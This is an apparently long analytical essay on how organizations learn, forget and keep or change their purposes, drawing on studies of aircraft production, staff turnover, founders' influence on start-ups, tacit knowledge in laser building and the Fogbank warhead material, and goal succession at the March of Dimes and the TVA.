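Commercial aircraft production is a better test in one respect, because orders rise and fall more than in wartime. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, and found that the firm forgot as well as learned. Sune and Fernandez give Benkard's estimate as 61 percent of experience retained over a year, which corresponds to a monthly λ of about 0.96. That rate of forgetting is slow enough to be plausible, but it would still hurt a manufacturer during a long slump.

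Strikes provide a separate check on forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, questioned how much manufacturers forget. According to the Minneapolis Fed's account of the research, *Is forgetting a problem*, costs at the plants that made the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the line and kept their own knowledge in use.

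This is strong evidence against very fast forgetting but only weak evidence against Benkard's estimate. Suppose a strike stops production completely for two months and, as before, each doubling of K saves 20 percent. With λ at 0.75, the plant would lose 44 percent of its stock and need about 20 percent more hours per aircraft when work resumed. With λ at 0.96, it would lose 8 percent and need about 3 percent more hours, which would also look like a slight rise in costs. Strikers also usually come back, so a strike is more like a long holiday than like turnover.

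In 1995, Eric Darr, Argote and Epple published the fastest estimated rate of forgetting in this literature, from a study of 36 pizza stores owned by ten franchisees. Sune and Fernandez report that the study estimated a store kept only 47.4 percent of its knowledge from the start of a month to the end. At that rate, 11 percent survives for three months and practically nothing survives for a year. Darr, Argote and Epple suggested high turnover as one possible cause, but López and Suñé note that the data did not confirm it. The estimate is hard to take literally, because a store that closed for the winter would still have its ovens and recipes in spring, and probably a manager who remembered how to plan for a busy night.

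The three best-known studies of forgetting either did not test turnover or could not link it to forgetting. López and Suñé argue that the observations were too far apart to show an effect. If new staff slow a workplace down for two weeks and then catch up, monthly or yearly figures may hide the dip.

Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records on individual workers at ambulance companies to separate the loss of skill among people who stayed from the loss caused by people leaving. Both contributed to forgetting, but turnover contributed about twice as much. Ambulance companies may lose so much ability when people leave because crews work away from the office with few colleagues to consult, whereas a shipyard can rely on drawings, jigs and foremen.

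### The car plant's second shift

Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson had unusually detailed data from a large carmaker's assembly plant, covering hundreds of processes along the line. The plant began production with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift started near the level of performance the first had reached by then. If the first shift's improvement had depended mainly on its workers' own knowledge and skill, the second should have started badly and gone through the same improvement.

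Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, conclude that the plant's workers did not retain most of the knowledge, even though the learning had happened largely through them. They connect this with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker on the first shift might keep scratching a door because the parts rack stands too close to the car. If the worker reports the problem and an engineer moves the rack, the change also prevents scratches on the second shift.

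This is the cleanest demonstration in the production data that know-how can pass to new people through equipment and procedures. However, the first shift still worked in the same building and could answer questions, and the engineers and managers who had made the changes were still there too. The result therefore shows that a plant can add new workers without starting again, but not that it could lose the old ones. Solving a later problem with the rack might well require someone who remembers why it was put there.

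### When turnover hurts

If procedures can hold know-how, turnover should do less damage where people follow them. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman tested this in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, using 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. They then divided the stores by "process conformance", meaning how strictly managers held staff to the chain's prescribed procedures. Higher turnover hurt performance markedly in stores where managers tolerated deviations, but had no negative effect in the strict stores.

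All the stores belonged to one chain and had the same manuals, but they differed in whether managers enforced them. A written procedure does little for newcomers if staff ignore it, because they then have to learn the local way of working from colleagues and lose that source when those colleagues leave. But managers who enforce procedures may also be better at training people or planning shifts. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks, which describes bookkeeping or shelf stacking better than product design.

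Sune and Fernandez found a similar pattern in university teaching. They held 52 interviews in one management department about 33 occasions when a new person took over a role in a course. New lecturers typically spent four hours preparing each class hour, compared with one for an experienced lecturer, and took at least three semesters to become expert. Handovers were easier when the coordinator had written down the exercises, notes, pace and common questions, and harder when each lecturer specialized in different material, since nobody else could then cover for the one who had left. This pilot study relied on people's recollections, but it helps explain how standardization works. Newcomers did most of the extra work in their evenings, so it would not show up in a record of the department's output.

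Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, analysed information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies from fiscal year 2015 to 2021. Turnover among IT staff was associated with project delays. Standardized tasks and central authority under a chief information officer reduced these delays, especially when staff left voluntarily and when managers left. Hong's explanation is that the agency's structure retains knowledge of how to do the work, so less of it is lost when any one person leaves.

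That explanation is plausible, but Hong could not observe the knowledge itself. A chief information officer with more authority might also reduce delays after a resignation by moving staff from other projects or refusing new requests. The data also end before a much larger shock in 2025, when 352,285 people left or lost federal jobs, according to official figures reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. More than 17,000 of them had worked in IT management or telecommunications, and about half of that group left through a deferred resignation programme. An agency can pass a standard procedure to one replacement fairly easily if the rest of the team already knows it, but we cannot infer from the years Hong studied that the procedure would survive the loss of much of the team.

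New workers can lower productivity even when no experienced employee leaves. López and Suñé studied workers who cut up salted codfish with mechanical saws, recording who was on the line in each of 225 shifts. At first, about three permanent employees did the cutting. When demand rose, the firm expanded the line to between six and ten people, including temporary workers who came and went. The machines, layout and supervisors stayed the same. Beginners worked slowly because they were afraid of the blade, and productivity fell even though the line's total experience grew.

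López and Suñé measured experience as the number of shifts a person had worked in the job, up to 100. Three veterans with at least 100 shifts each have an average experience of 100. If four beginners with no shifts join them, the average drops to 43, although the veterans know just as much as before. López and Suñé call this forgetting, but *dilution* is a better word, because by their definition dismissing the beginners would count as learning. The distinction matters because an organization that has diluted its experience can recover by waiting for the newcomers to improve, while one that has lost its last expert may have nobody to teach them.

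The effect of turnover probably also depends on how much of it there is. Glebbeek and Bax's 2004 study, as summarized by Sune and Fernandez, examined the offices of a temporary employment agency. High turnover reduced performance, apparently because departing staff took their knowledge of clients with them, but there was some sign that low turnover was harmless or even helpful. This agrees loosely with March's simulations, in which a little turnover improved the organization's beliefs.

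### Unexpected deaths

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that people don't leave at random. They may quit because a store is already failing or a project is already late, and then the poor performance explains the turnover. Economists have therefore looked for departures unrelated to how the organization is doing, and an unexpected death is about as close as they can get.

Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventors had died prematurely. Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by about 15 percent. The loss came mainly from teams that had worked closely together, and disruption at the employer did not explain it. The survivors still had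 their own skills and could find other partners, but no new partner could bring the way of working that the original pair had taken years to build. Nelson and Winter's crane operator and signalling worker had the same kind of working relationship.

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining (2022) studied unexpected deaths of employees at small German firms. After a death, the remaining workers' pay rose on average, especially in the same occupation, which suggests that firms could not immediately hire an equivalent replacement. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, however, pay fell among colleagues in other occupations, presumably because they could do less without that person.

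A death rules out any handover, so these studies probably overstate the harm done by an ordinary resignation. They also cover only one loss at a time. Firms can prepare for larger losses to some extent, according to Galan's 2023 review, *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*. For example, Brymer and Sirmon (2018) found that professional service firms were better prepared for several sudden departures if they had concentrated their staff in fewer services or locations, where people shared more of what they knew. Exit interviews are less reliable, since departing staff may not want to share anything. Galan also describes a proposal that firms with high turnover should document their knowledge and keep recruiting, while firms with low turnover should rely on personal contact and try hard to keep their staff. A firm that relies on personal contact and then loses its staff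 may have little record of what they knew.

### Productivity and purpose

Output per worker can rise while an organization gives up part of its goal. Thompson's 1997 paper links the gains at Calship to falling quality as well as to changes in equipment. It measures quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Ships that later cracked still counted as output. We can't tell from the hours per ship whether the yard chose to accept more fractures, which may have been reasonable in 1942 when the Allies needed ships quickly, or drifted into it without anyone deciding.

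In the retail chain, by contrast, performance in the strict stores stayed steady whether the clerks cared about serving customers or only followed the manual. The difference would matter if head office rewrote the manual to favour quick sales over good advice, because clerks who only follow procedures would follow the new manual as faithfully as the old one. Strict procedures protect an organization's performance from clerk turnover, but they let whoever writes the procedures determine its goals.

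Sune and Fernandez's interviews contain a hint of this. Lecturers taught a course, while its coordinator decided what it covered and how to assess students. Courses changed more, and took much longer to settle, after a coordinator left than after a lecturer left. A change of content need not mean a change of aim, because a new coordinator may be looking for a better way to teach the same thing. Still, the replacement of one coordinator would be a better test of whether a course keeps its purpose than the replacement of several lecturers.

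*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, comes closer to measuring a change of direction. It examines the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those areas. People who had never worked with them published about 8 percent more, often as newcomers to the subject, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers could have continued the old programme, since the dead scientists' published work was still available, but many seem to have preferred their own ideas. An organization with a payroll, a manual or members who agreed to pursue one person's aims might keep its direction for longer, since a research area has none of these.

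## Long-term studies of founders' influence

Companies have payrolls and manuals, which research areas lack, so a founder's choices may last longer in a company. Sociologists have argued since the 1960s that these choices, and the circumstances in which founders made them, can shape an organization for decades. Most of the evidence is about how founders ran their organizations, and much less is about what they wanted to achieve.

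### The imprinting hypothesis

In his 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded. House building, for example, took shape in European cities before the Industrial Revolution, and builders in the 1960s still relied on craftsmen, craft unions and specialized subcontractors. Founders can build only with the skills, money, laws and ideas available to them, so organizations founded in the same period start out alike.

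Stinchcombe suggested several possible reasons why organizations keep the form they were founded with. The old form may still be the most efficient one. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it, or the organization may face too little competition to be harmed by keeping it. If the form lasts because it is efficient, as when a bakery keeps using ovens because it needs them to bake, the founding may have little to do with it.

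Researchers call the lasting effect of founding conditions *imprinting*, a term from the study of young birds that follow the first moving thing they see. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it as a process in which an organization takes on characteristics that reflect its surroundings during a brief sensitive period, and keeps them even though the surroundings later change substantially. To test this, a researcher has to know what the organization was like both at the start and now.

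### The Stanford study of young technology firms

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies collected both kinds of information in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) first reported on 100 firms, and the sample later grew. According to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), the researchers approached 376 firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology, and 173 took part. The firms had at least ten employees, and most were no more than ten years old when interviewers first visited in 1994 and 1995.

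Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. The answers differed in what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would control their work. Answers on these three points could combine in 36 ways, but only five combinations were common and coherent enough for the researchers to name.

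The last column of the table comes from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up with both interviews for 156 firms.

| Founder's model | Why employees stay | Why the firm hires them | What controls their work | Firms that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues | 25 of 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 6 of 13 |
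| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Fit with colleagues | Colleagues | 7 of 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 5 of 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss, directly | 3 of 5 |

The other 70 founders described other combinations. Hannan and colleagues count 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent, as having kept the founder's model, but this count treats all the unusual combinations as one category. About half the firms had kept the model by the stricter standard of the same answer on all three points.

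In many of these firms the founder was still in charge, so the model could persist without passing to anyone. Baron and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms still led by a founder had kept the model on all three points, compared with 23 percent of firms led by someone else. In the follow-up, 18 of the 60 firms (30 percent) that had hired an outsider as chief executive had kept the founder's model. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because many managers in Silicon Valley think alike. Pairing the 156 founders and chief executives at random would produce a match between 9 and 30 percent of the time, depending on how often the unusual combinations coincide. There is therefore little evidence that founders' models usually passed to outside successors, though boards may have hired some outsiders because they wanted a change.

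### When the model changed

Baron and colleagues had usable figures on staff turnover from 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 percent of their employees a year. The more the current model differed from the founder's, the higher the turnover. Their simplest regression predicts the square root of the turnover rate as 2.594 plus 0.660 for each point on which the model had changed. The gap between a firm that had changed on all three points and one that had changed on none is then

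(2.594 + 3 × 0.660)² − 2.594² ≈ 14 percentage points.

The article gives the gap as 3.9 points because it squares the difference between the two roots instead of subtracting their squares. The effect is much larger than the published figure.

Turnover also rose when a firm changed its chief executive, but that effect became insignificant once the researchers controlled for changes in the firm's model. Employees seem to have minded changes in how the firm was run more than the change of chief executive.

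The firms reported how long their current employees had been there, but not who had left. For each point on which the model had changed, the share of employees who had joined within the past six months was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was about 5 points lower. Baron and colleagues cautiously conclude that the departures came mainly from disenchanted long-serving employees. If so, a firm that abandons its founder's model also loses the people who could have taught that model to newcomers, and would find it hard to go back.

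Turnover was especially high when firms gave up the star or commitment model for an unusual combination or, in one case, for bureaucracy. The only firm that moved from bureaucracy to engineering had lower turnover than the firms that stayed bureaucratic. A single firm is weak evidence, but this case suggests that employees may be glad when a founder's methods are dropped.

### Firms that changed and died

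Survivorship bias could look like imprinting. Suppose young firms change their founders' models freely, but those that do tend to fail. Researchers who studied only the survivors would find the founders' models largely intact and might conclude that firms tend to keep them.

The Stanford researchers could test part of this because they followed the firms until June 2001. By then, 28 of the 154 firms in this analysis had failed, meaning they had closed, vanished or been sold in circumstances that commentators described as a failure. Hannan and colleagues found that firms which had changed the founder's model failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model made no appreciable difference.

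Firms that had changed their founder's model were therefore more likely to fail, so the early interviews, which reached only surviving firms, must overstate how often firms keep it. The firms in the follow-up failed at about 4 percent a year, which implies about 2 percent for those that had kept the model and 6 percent for those that had changed it. For a rough estimate of the overstatement, suppose the changes happened four years before the interviews and the same rates applied in those years. If 52 percent of the surviving firms had kept the model, then 48 percent of the original group had, so survivorship would hardly matter. But very young firms often fail much faster. At yearly rates of 10 and 30 percent, only 33 percent of the original group would have kept the model, and survivorship would account for more than a third of the apparent persistence. We can't tell which estimate is closer,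 because the study has no record of firms that failed before the researchers could sample them.

The higher failure rate also doesn't prove that changing the model caused firms to fail, because a firm might change its model when it is already in trouble and then fail because of that trouble. Hannan and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change. They also examined 42 firms that went public during the study. On the first day of trading, investors valued the firms that had changed their model about the same as the others, but the market value of those firms then grew more slowly. For firms that had changed without hiring an outsider, the estimated gap was 5 percent a month. Over three years, that gap would make a firm that kept its model worth almost six times as much as one that changed it, a difference too large to take literally.

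### Jobs that keep the shape of their first holder

M. Diane Burton, one of the Stanford researchers, and Christine Beckman found a more direct kind of transmission in *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), which also used young Silicon Valley firms. They studied the marks that the first holder of a job leaves on it, which they called *position imprints*. Suppose a start-up's first head of marketing is an engineer who takes on technical work that marketing heads elsewhere would not do, and colleagues come to depend on it. The next head of marketing inherits those tasks and expectations, and may struggle with them after a conventional marketing career.

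Burton and Beckman found that successors left at lower rates if their background resembled that of the job's first holder, even if that background was unusual for the job. Successors who resembled the first holder and also had a typical background stayed longest. The job's history within the firm seems to have mattered more than industry norms about who should do it.

Here the role preserves some of the first holder's influence after that person has left, even if the successor never met them. But Burton and Beckman measured whether successors left, not what they did or wanted in the job. Colleagues who remember the first holder may also preserve some of this influence, so the effect might fade if they left too.

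### What keeps the mark in place

A founder's methods could persist because the firm keeps hiring similar people, because it trains newcomers in those methods, because some members would be worse off if the methods changed, or because the firm's structure is hard to rebuild. Researchers can switch off either of the first two mechanisms in the formal models.

The Stanford data support the last explanation best. In earlier work that Baron and colleagues summarize, the founder's original model predicted how much managerial and administrative staff a firm had at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not. A new chief executive can adopt a new philosophy quickly, but departments and job descriptions take longer to change. The finding also makes it less likely that founders misremembered their original models to fit the present firm, because the current chief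 executives' descriptions should then have predicted staffing better.

The evidence that vested interests preserve a founder's influence is weaker. Veterans apparently left after a change, as they would if they had status to lose. But they would also have left if they had absorbed the old culture, or if the founder had chosen them because they already liked it. To separate the effects of hiring and training, researchers would need to measure employees' values on arrival and again years later, which the Stanford study did not do.

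*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that focused on founders' premature deaths, found that employee turnover rose after founders departed. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. This suggests learning on the job, since the years together should have mattered less if those employees had simply arrived well suited to the founder. It does not rule out selection, however, because people who suit a founder also tend to stay longer. The effect was also stronger in older and larger start-ups, where one might expect procedures to have replaced the founder.

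Early employees matter too. In research by Kim (2023) and several co-authors, start-ups that lost a first-year employee to premature death had lower revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing a later recruit did only slight, temporary harm. The early employees evidently had something the firm could not easily replace, though revenue can't show whether it was skill, contacts or a sense of the firm's purpose.

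### The founder's methods and the founder's purpose

The Stanford models describe ways of managing people, so a firm could keep the engineering model while switching from medical instruments to missile parts, or become a bureaucracy and go on making the same instruments. In 1984, Hannan and John Freeman ranked an organization's mission as the hardest of its core features to change, ahead of its form of authority, technology and marketing strategy. The Stanford study did not test that ranking, but one of its interviews shows that a firm can reach its goal and need another while the founder is still there. The founder and chief executive of a biotechnology instrument company told Baron and colleagues that everyone had worked for six years to take the company public. Now that it was public, management was choosing a new overall goal, perhaps $100 million.

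Recent research on founder succession is somewhat more relevant to whether organizations keep their purpose. Minjae Kim and Daniel Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, compared start-ups that had lost a founder to premature death with similar start-ups that had not. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, they used data on 33,000 firms from 1990 to 2015 and counted a firm as changing if it moved to a new industry or location. Firms that lost a founder were less likely to change, especially in a recession. The size of the drop is less clear, since Rice Business gives about 24 percent and Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* gives about 50 percent.

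Kim and Kim's finding of less change after founders' sudden deaths seems to conflict with Haveman and Khaire (2004), who note that organizations often change strategy after their founders leave, partly because successors tend to come from outside. A board that replaces a founder often wants a new strategy, whereas a sudden death doesn't reflect a board's decision. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Kim and Kim also found less change after founder departures in general. The studies also measure different things, since a new chief executive can overhaul a software firm's strategy while keeping the firm in the software industry.

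A firm may stay in its founder's industry because its members share the founder's purpose, or because no remaining member has the authority to move it to another. Kim and Kim favour the second kind of explanation, since founders can bring together the resources needed to change industry. Losing a founder had a weaker effect when that founder had long experience in the industry, which suggests that such founders had been keeping their firms there.

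*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance (2022)* examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that the harm to small start-ups was mainly a lower chance of survival. The small firms that depended most on their founders are therefore likely to be missing from later studies of how founders' influence lasts.

Industry is a poor measure of purpose. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the online radio service Pandora, wanted lesser-known musicians to find listeners, and for years he refused to give up curated radio even as Spotify's on-demand service drew listeners away. A successor could have pursued the same aim without curated radio, for instance by promoting unknown musicians within an on-demand service. Data on industry and location would barely distinguish that successor from one who cared only about subscriptions.

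Other researchers have studied values directly. Bednar and Brown (2024), in *Organizational Ghosts*, examine how a departed leader can become a group's model of what a member should be, and so continue to influence current members. Nicholas Burton (not the Stanford researcher), Sinnicks and Hedley used the archives of Rathbones, a British investment manager that began as a Liverpool timber merchant nearly 300 years ago, to argue that a "social legacy" of values gave the firm continuity through crises. If they are right, at least part of the firm's purpose outlasted almost every method its founders used. But Rathbones is a single firm that survived, and other merchant families may have passed on their values just as carefully and still gone bankrupt.

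## Case histories of tacit knowledge lost and missions changed

An archive like the one at Rathbones holds what earlier members wrote down. How far their successors could carry on from it alone depends on how much of people's knowledge can be written down. Philosophers, sociologists and economists disagree about this, and much of their evidence comes from case histories. In some cases an organization still wanted the same result but no longer knew how to get it, while in others it kept its skills but began using them for something else.

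### What people know but cannot tell

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cyclists, who know how to keep their balance, though most can't explain how they do it. Someone with a completely wrong explanation can still cycle perfectly well. Recognizing faces is similar. British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others, even though the same witness might recognize the person at a glance.

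Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words, but only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and thereby discovers something the teacher could not say. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, for example, but students still have to learn to recognize them at the bedside.

Polanyi accepted that researchers can later describe parts of a skill. He gave a formula for cycling, which Thornton (2013) reproduces in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride a bicycle by working this out, though a robot with faster reactions might. A written description of a skill can therefore be enough for some readers but useless to others.

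### Why no rule is enough by itself

Suppose the founder of a private library leaves the rule "Lend to anyone with a serious purpose." A new librarian doesn't know what counts as serious, so a colleague adds that study is serious. Then a novelist asks to borrow a book on poisons, and the librarian needs to know whether this counts as study. Each new rule also has to be interpreted, so if applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply the first one.

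This is the *regress argument*, which has several forms. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation" and that people show this grasp by what they do. Gilbert Ryle adapted his version from Lewis Carroll, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells it. A student understands an argument's premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still can't see it. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule means being able to do something, and that more information won't supply that ability.

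Philosophers have challenged the regress argument in several ways. A person leaving a room turns the doorknob without first thinking about how doors work, so perhaps people can use what they know without consulting it, and the regress never begins. Carroll's student may not have understood the premises. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, argues that shared practices don't stop the regress, because if explanations of rules regress, explanations of practices do too. According to the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons (2011), saying that tacit knowledge stops the regress keeps part of the picture of rules that Wittgenstein was attacking.

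These replies mostly concern what knowledge is. Even if they are right, a document can't guarantee that its readers will apply it as its author would have. In a working library, colleagues correct a newcomer whose idea of a serious purpose is too strict. A strict reading and a generous one both fit the text, so if all the colleagues leave at once, nobody remains who can say which the founder meant. The problem affects written goals as much as written methods, including those people write for AI agents.

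### Lasers built from articles

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. None of these scientists had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device also failed.

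In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins described one reason a laser built from a circuit diagram might not work. Builders naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long and gave it too much inductance. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too, though in the early days they didn't necessarily know why it mattered.

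Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

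Scientists deliberately left some details out of the articles because their laboratories were competing, and several answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) therefore separates deliberate concealment from four other reasons why personal contact helps. The two sides may not realize which details the other needs to hear. Some things are easier to show than to describe. People may pass on a habit without either side noticing that it matters. And nobody can yet fully explain some abilities, such as speaking grammatically.

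The 2001 paper is about measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported figures about eight times higher than anyone in the West could obtain, and nobody elsewhere matched them for about twenty years. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. In June 1999, after another week of working side by side, they obtained a comparably high reading. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had passed to someone new.

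Collins warned that the laser was an unusually good example for the argument because the field was new and few scientists had learned the relevant skills during their training. It was also an easy case because every laboratory had the same goal and could tell it had failed when the apparatus produced no beam. Someone who misunderstands a vague purpose they inherited may get no such sign of failure.

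### The economists' reply

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) present a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, and Kimble explains their argument in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. They set aside knowledge that nobody could ever put into words as "not very interesting". They argue that people could write down much of the rest but haven't, because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Some of it is already written down, but an observer may mistake it for tacit knowledge because scientists know their field's standard texts so well that they never open them.

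Collins's laser study offers some support for this. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, so its authors could evidently write down far more than the first articles had. But before following the article, scientists at an American laboratory telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result.

Writing things down also takes one person's time for the benefit of others. A technician who spends a month documenting a process loses a month of other work, while the main beneficiary may be a successor who hasn't been hired yet. An organization can therefore fail to record something well worth recording because the people who would have gained weren't there to ask for it.

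The economists suggest that a group writes down its aims and procedures when members disagree, because they need something to settle the dispute. When everyone agrees on what to do and why, they can rely on a tacit agreement. A group may therefore document its purpose least when its members share it most completely. This does no harm while those members stay, but their successors may find detailed rules about parking and expenses and almost nothing about why the organization exists.

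Kimble objects that people can't neatly separate the part of a skill they can write down from the part they can't. When Xerox tried to record how its staff worked, it captured the official version and missed practices that later proved vital. In the laser case, by contrast, early builders left out the warning to keep the wire short because they didn't know its length mattered. The warning would have taken one sentence, so the effort of writing it can hardly explain the omission.

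### The same goal without the know-how

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections that the work depends on knowledge that people have but documents don't contain. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would still have the physics, but redeveloping them would partly resemble inventing them afresh.

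An article in The Independent gives an example of how easily outsiders underestimate the work of building an atomic bomb. During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

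Nobody has stopped design to test this argument, but a smaller loss provides a partial test. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for one of its warheads, and later closed the production facility. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, officials decided in 2000 to make it again to refurbish the warheads. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the US Government Accountability Office's explanation of what went wrong: the responsible agency had kept few records, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. The refurbishment fell more than a year behind.

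Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. In a retelling by Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the material needed a particular impurity, but the original makers had not realized this. When production resumed, a newer cleaning process removed the source of the impurity, and the product no longer came out right.

If so, the Accountability Office's explanation is incomplete. Nobody could have learned to preserve the impurity from fuller records or from the retired staff, because the staff never knew about it. The old ingredients and cleaning process had contributed to the result without anyone noticing. Good records could still have helped investigators find the difference between the old and new processes, but only after something had gone wrong.

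Thornton makes a related objection to Collins's account of the short wires. If scientists copied a feature without noticing it, Thornton argues, it is hard to say that anyone *knew* it, even tacitly. On that view, the warhead programme lost some know-how through retirements, but it never had the knowledge that turned out to be crucial. It lost the conditions under which its ignorance did no harm. An organization whose only protection is interviewing departing experts will miss losses of this kind. Programmers may also miss them when they replace a part of an old system that seems to do nothing.

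The agency recovered the know-how because it still had the goal and the money. It reported, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it had resolved every problem and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that others had cited the loss as a reason to design replacement warheads, but argues that the government had only needed to give production some priority. The agency and its critics both had an interest in how serious the loss looked, but they agree that it was reversible.

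For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument gives only limited support to the hope that forgetting will make disarmament permanent. An organization that has forgotten how to do something can relearn it if it still wants the result. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes in its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

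### New purposes for old organizations

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers raised money across the country through the March of Dimes. In April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had supported, worked. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills predicted that the foundation would adapt to its success, partly because its volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis.

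*Goal succession* is the adoption of a new purpose after an organization achieves or abandons its first. The foundation did not need new people to do this. Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, led it from 1938 until 1972, through both the fight against polio and the change of purpose. The foundation could apply what it already knew about raising money, running local chapters and paying for medical research to the new cause.

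As with the Latin dictionary, whether the foundation kept its purpose depends on how broadly we describe that purpose. It finished its work on polio but went on protecting children from disabling conditions. The broader description is reasonable, but anyone who chooses a purpose afterwards can find one that covers both the old work and the new. A fairer test would use what the founders and early volunteers said they wanted before the vaccine existed.

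Sills compared the foundation with other voluntary organizations that had succeeded or failed in different ways. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, for instance, kept opposing alcohol after the repeal of Prohibition, when much of its middle-class public had come to accept moderate drinking, and its influence declined. It stayed more faithful to its original goal than the polio foundation did. Members who care about the cause and members who care about the organization could reasonably disagree about whether the union or the foundation had failed.

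Purposes can also change without announcement. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local "grass roots" institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. Philip Selznick, who did fieldwork there in the early 1940s, described the consequences in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

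The local institutions in the Authority's farm programme were mainly the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation and to better-off farmers. Selznick called this arrangement *co-optation*, in which an organization brings outside groups into its decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority gained allies that could defend it, but it gave them influence over what it did. The Authority's agricultural staff opposed federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and the Authority retreated from a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

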